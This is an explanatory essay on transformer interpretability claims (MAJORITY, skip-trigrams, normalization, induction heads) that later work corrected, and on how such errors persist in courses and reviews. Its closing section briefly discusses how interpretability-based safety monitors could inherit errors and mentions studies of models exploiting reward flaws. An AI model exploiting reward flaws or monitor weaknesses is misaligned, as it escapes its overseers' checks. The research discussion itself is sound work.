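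Merrill and colleagues proved in 2022 that a one-layer transformer can recognize MAJORITY. Their hand-built model attends evenly to all symbols and checks whether the average is above 0.5. The 2026 experiment trained a tiny model with one head and no position encoding, MLP layer, normalization or skip connections. Each vector was a single number, so two scores described the attention pattern, one for pairs of equal symbols and one for different symbols. In the hand-built model, the two scores are equal.

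In all ten training runs, the attention scores ended up near +0.55 for equal symbols and −0.55 for different ones, so 1s attended mostly to 1s and 0s mostly to 0s. On a string with six 1s and five 0s, every position in the hand-built model puts 55% of its attention on the 1s. In the trained model, each 1 puts about 78% of its attention on the 1s and each 0 puts about 29% there, for an average of 56%. Both models answer correctly, but someone who expected the trained model to use the method from the proof would misdescribe its attention.

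The proof uses a form of attention in which the highest-scoring positions share all the weight equally. Training with it did not reliably lead to the hand-built solution either. With little data, only about half the runs succeeded. Nearly all of those worked by grouping equal symbols, and one came close to spreading attention evenly. With more data, about nine in ten runs succeeded, again by grouping.

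The optimizer and the training data also mattered. With Adam, models trained on strings of 11 symbols were always right on strings of 301, while models of the same size trained with plain gradient descent did no better than chance. Random strings of even length include ties, which made up about 22% of the training data and counted as "no majority". Models averaged 71% accuracy when trained on this data and 96% once the experimenter removed the ties. The hand-built model handles even and odd lengths equally well, so the proof contains no sign of this problem.

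## How the errors were corrected, and why the simplifications persist

An experimenter had to train a model on MAJORITY to find out that the model would not use the method in the proof. Researchers also found most of the other errors only by building a counterexample or measuring a trained model, often years after the original claim.

| Claim and date | What it left out | Who found the problem, and when | Form of the correction | Change to the original |
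|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention can't model PARITY (2019) | LayerNorm, and the difference between low confidence and error | Chiang and Cholak, 2022 | Later paper | None reported |
| The logit lens shows a model's developing prediction (2020) | What later layers usually add | Belrose and colleagues, 2023 | Later paper | None reported |
| Normalization plays no role in rank collapse (2021) | The separate scale at each position | Wu and colleagues, 2024 | Later paper | None reported |
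| A one-layer attention-only model is a set of bigrams and skip-trigrams (2021) | Competition between tokens for attention | Shlegeris, 2023 | Forum exchange | None by July 2026 |
| A two-layer model has only one significant link between heads' layers (2021) | Nothing (a software bug caused the error) | The paper's own team, by 2023 | Note on the page | Notice and new diagram added, old diagram and text kept |
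| No coordinate of the residual stream is special (2021) | The optimizer | Dettmers, then Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023 | Later paper on the same site | None by July 2026 |
| The normalization scale is a constant (2021) | Its dependence on the whole stream | Rushing and Nanda, 2024; Baroni and colleagues, 2025 | Later papers | None by July 2026 |
| Induction heads may perform most in-context learning in large models (2022) | Few-shot tasks | Yin and Steinhardt, 2025 | Later paper | None reported |
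| Incompatible skip-trigrams have to be spread over several heads (May 2023) | One head's ability to cancel another | Anthropic researchers, July 2023 | Later note on the same site | None reported |

"None reported" means that the later work mentions no revision, though the original may have had one.

To their credit, members of the original team found or helped to find four of the nine problems. But only one correction, for the software bug, appears where every reader of the original will see it.

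### What the 2021 page says now

Elhage and colleagues put a short notice directly above the faulty diagram, and a longer comment by Olah further down shows the old and new versions together. They did not change the surrounding text, which still reports significant composition "only with one layer 0 head", so a reader has to follow the notice to learn that this sentence is out of date.

Olah had also told Shlegeris that he planned to add a clarification about skip-trigrams, with a link to the four-string example. In July 2026 the page had neither the clarification nor the link. Its opening claim about one-layer models and the footnote that treats the normalization scale as constant were also unchanged. Olah's summary of later research on the same page stops in February 2023. In it, he credits Redwood's causal scrubbing with describing induction heads more rigorously, but does not mention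 the four-string example or the discovery that some coordinates are special.

The team made small changes to the paper, and thanks three readers by name for reporting typos and broken links. Olah wrote in the forum thread that he would generally rather continue the discussion "by just writing future papers", which is probably why the clarification is missing. Writing new papers may be a good use of a researcher's time, but new readers still start with the old one.

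### No retractions

No one appears to have formally retracted any of these papers. Retraction would not suit most of them, because the results were largely sound and only the general claims went too far. But Anthropic publishes the 2021 paper and its successors on its own site, so no outside editor could have demanded a retraction. On forums, objections appear directly under the post they concern, but people who read the criticized paper elsewhere won't see them.

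Conference papers are no easier to correct. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the largest machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no way for authors to attach a correction. Authors can withdraw a paper after acceptance, but they rarely do, and nobody can make them. A laboratory's own site has an advantage here, since Olah could put his correction next to the diagram.

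Criticism published elsewhere is easy to miss. For example, the online journal Distill, whose discussion format inspired the one on Anthropic's site, published a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples. The critique has 2% as many citations as the paper. Schaeffer and colleagues also describe a researcher who found that a new optimizer had been compared with a badly tuned rival but reported this only on Twitter because the field would not value a paper about it.

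Schaeffer and colleagues proposed at NeurIPS 2025 that conferences, including NeurIPS, add a track for refutations and critiques, where researchers could also criticize their own earlier work. They describe the track mainly as a place to re-examine conference papers, so it is unclear whether a critique of a paper on a laboratory's site would qualify. They acknowledge that their case relies partly on anecdotes, and several of their examples are disputes they took part in.

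### How courses and summaries pass the claims on

Many newcomers meet these ideas in a course. ARENA, which trains AI safety engineers, builds exercises from published papers. *How ARENA course material gets made* explains that its introduction to mechanistic interpretability also introduces TransformerLens, so students learn the software and the teaching model together. BlueDot, which also teaches AI safety, lists an introduction to the same two subjects, TransformerLens and induction heads, in its *Unit 2*.

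Software can spread corrections as well as errors. TransformerLens adds a BOS token by default, which keeps the first word of a text from becoming an attention sink, even if the user has never heard of attention sinks. But a correction to a written claim spreads only if each new author knows about it and includes it.

None of five introductions online in 2025 or 2026 mentions Shlegeris's example or the corrected diagram. One of them, *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), repeats the claim that a one-layer model is an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams. It also says that the two-layer model uses composition "almost entirely for one thing", building induction heads. The correction doesn't contradict this, because the additional links also feed induction heads. But the review's description of the circuit includes only the previous-token head.

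*Circuits are all you need (or how to look inside transformers)*, an undated walkthrough, makes a stronger claim than the original by presenting the unwanted "keep … in bay" as a fundamental limitation of one-layer models. The limitation applies only to individual heads.

Later work also drops qualifications. The 2021 paper says normalization can be merged with the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". The April 2026 review says it can be "approximately merged", and that leaving it out helps to "strip away noise". But confidence neurons work by changing that scaling, so what the review calls noise includes something the model uses.

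cohlem (2025), in *Interpretability*, a set of study notes, asks readers to assume that different kinds of information in the residual stream are at right angles, so that one can pick out the token and position parts independently. Menary and colleagues proved that right angles are not enough in a model with normalization.

The confusion over in-context learning persists too. *Circuits & Induction Heads*, part of an online guide to AI safety, says that induction heads form when a model suddenly gets good at few-shot tasks and that ablating them degrades this ability. Yin and Steinhardt traced most of that decline to function vector heads.

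Practical warnings seem to spread more easily. cohlem advises against zero ablation and says that an attention pattern alone can't show whether a model uses the information a head moves. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, apparently an unofficial companion to the course, describes attention patterns as clues, not proof, and explains that heads often attend to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token by default. But it tells students that a component with a positive direct logit attribution score helps the model reach the right answer, even though a head in the four-layer model that Janiak and colleagues studied had high scores and almost no net effect.

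Five pages, three of them undated, can't show how common these omissions are. The difference between warnings and corrected claims may arise because students need the warnings to do the exercises but can finish an exercise on skip-trigrams without learning where the description fails.

### Toy models or narrow tasks

Simplified models also persist because some researchers have good reasons to prefer them. In the discussion of Shlegeris's example, Olah said he distrusted narrow tasks because of superposition. Real language models seem to use it heavily, so the components in one circuit probably take part in others too, and a researcher who looks at only one kind of prompt may not notice this.

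A toy model trained on a single task often has spare capacity and may not need superposition. If it uses superposition anyway, a researcher who studies the model on all its training data will see the effects as errors that the explanation doesn't account for. Olah also thought that a toy model's limitations were easier to recognize.

A commenter in the thread replied that the same argument applied to the 2021 paper, because its account of induction heads also describes what certain heads do on certain texts, and those heads do an unknown amount of other work elsewhere. The commenter conceded that induction is useful on far more text than indirect object identification is. Olah moderately disagreed.

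A Redwood researcher mostly accepted Olah's comparison, and agreed that studying a real model on a narrow task was not clearly better than training a toy model on that task. After skimming between 10,000 and 100,000 passages of web text, the researcher thought that indirect object identification, as usually formulated, was not very central to what a language model has to do. The remaining reason to study narrow tasks was that a model may behave strangely in one narrow situation, and people will want to know why. Even then, the explanation would probably have to mention how the model behaves elsewhere.

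Arthur Conmy, who helped trace GPT-2 Small's circuit for that task, defended the work more firmly in another discussion. He said its explanation "generalises fairly well" and cited adversarial examples that Variengien had found. Olah is more guarded in his summary on the 2021 page, noting in brackets that the team analysed the circuit only on a narrow range of text.

Small models can be hard to understand too. Anthropic researchers report in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they failed to reverse engineer small networks for MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. A network with no hidden layer was fairly easy to analyse, because each pixel counts as evidence for or against each digit. With one hidden layer, the neurons seemed "inscrutable". An MLP layer contains such a hidden layer, so the 2021 models were easy to understand partly because they were small and partly because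 they had no MLP layers.

### Stand-ins that match only on familiar data

Both sides want explanations that hold on unfamiliar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this by simplifying trained transformers and comparing them with the originals. They simplified the queries and keys of a head, as researchers often do to make its behaviour easier to see, but kept LayerNorm and the MLP layers.

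In one method, they recorded the queries and keys on 1,000 training sequences and found the $r$ directions that captured most of them. They then computed each attention score from those directions alone:

$$q_i \cdot k_j \;\approx\; q_i^{\top} V_r V_r^{\top} k_j,$$

where the columns of $V_r$ are the chosen directions. In another, they sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. A third method left the scores alone but gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position. This is the hard attention that Hahn used in the proof about PARITY.

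The first task was to close brackets in the right order. There were 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep in training. The model had two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP. The first head helped compute how deeply nested each bracket was, and the second used that depth to find the most recent bracket that was still open.

With only four directions for the second head, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Because the familiar test strings were shorter, Friedman and colleagues also tested new arrangements in short and long strings separately.

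The simplified queries and keys seemed to preserve coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lose finer distinctions. Suppose the first entry of a key is 10 at odd depths and −10 at even depths, and the second entry is a tenth of the depth. Dropping the second entry leaves the keys for depths 3 and 4 far apart but makes the keys for depths 3 and 5 identical, so the head can no longer distinguish depth 3 from depth 5.

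On strings with brackets nested more deeply than in training, the original model closed about 75% of brackets correctly. A simplified version with eight directions failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. The simplified version with hard attention did slightly better than the original, although it had matched the original on every other test. In some cases, the original's second attention head gave the right bracket the most attention but also gave too much to others. Researchers who relied on these simplified versions could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well the original would do in a new situation.

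Friedman and colleagues then trained larger models, with four layers of four heads, to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same among the characters the original model had predicted correctly. Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not seen in training. But it was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, possibly because programmers' code offers other clues to the right bracket.

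The gap was especially large when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. One head behaved like an induction head, and reducing it alone from 64 directions to 16 lowered agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on an unfamiliar language. Simplifying heads had less effect on predictions of spaces and Java keywords, where nearby characters often provide enough information.

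These results support Olah's concern about explanations that hold only on a narrow set of examples. The bracket models were toy models trained on a narrow task, so choosing a toy model doesn't remove the problem. Researchers still have to test the explanation on inputs unlike the ones they used to develop it. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the gaps might shrink if researchers chose the directions using more varied data. They did not test large language models or simplify whole circuits at once, which they thought might cause larger errors.

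### Safety decisions

None of the work described so far reports an audit, monitor or deployment decision that relied on one of the corrected claims. This is only weak evidence that no such case exists, because a company could have relied on such a claim internally without publishing it.

The closest documented examples are methods. A developer who adopted DoLa because of its original results could have made a model less truthful, since DoLa had that effect on some models in later tests. By contrast, a method for detecting prompt injection relied on a correction, the tuned lens. A monitor based on direct logit attribution could have errors like those in GPT-2 Small, which averaged 49%.

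The corrected work has also influenced arguments about what safety researchers can hope to achieve. *Circuits & Induction Heads* uses the 2021 findings as proof that people can recover real algorithms from a model's weights, and so can in principle audit its computations. That argument needs only one good example, and induction heads still provide it, even though the circuit is more complicated than it first seemed. They are much weaker evidence that anyone can audit a current large model, and the guide warns that the circuits were found in tiny models.

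Later work can also rely on an error without anyone checking whether it affected the findings. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a formula that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 for how much a model's outputs change when one always picks the best of several samples. Other researchers used it to study the safety problem of models exploiting flaws in the reward they are trained on, but the formula gives only a loose upper bound. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no one who has checked whether the correct calculation would change those studies' findings, and no one appears to have done a similar review of the safety research that cites the 2021 transformer paper.
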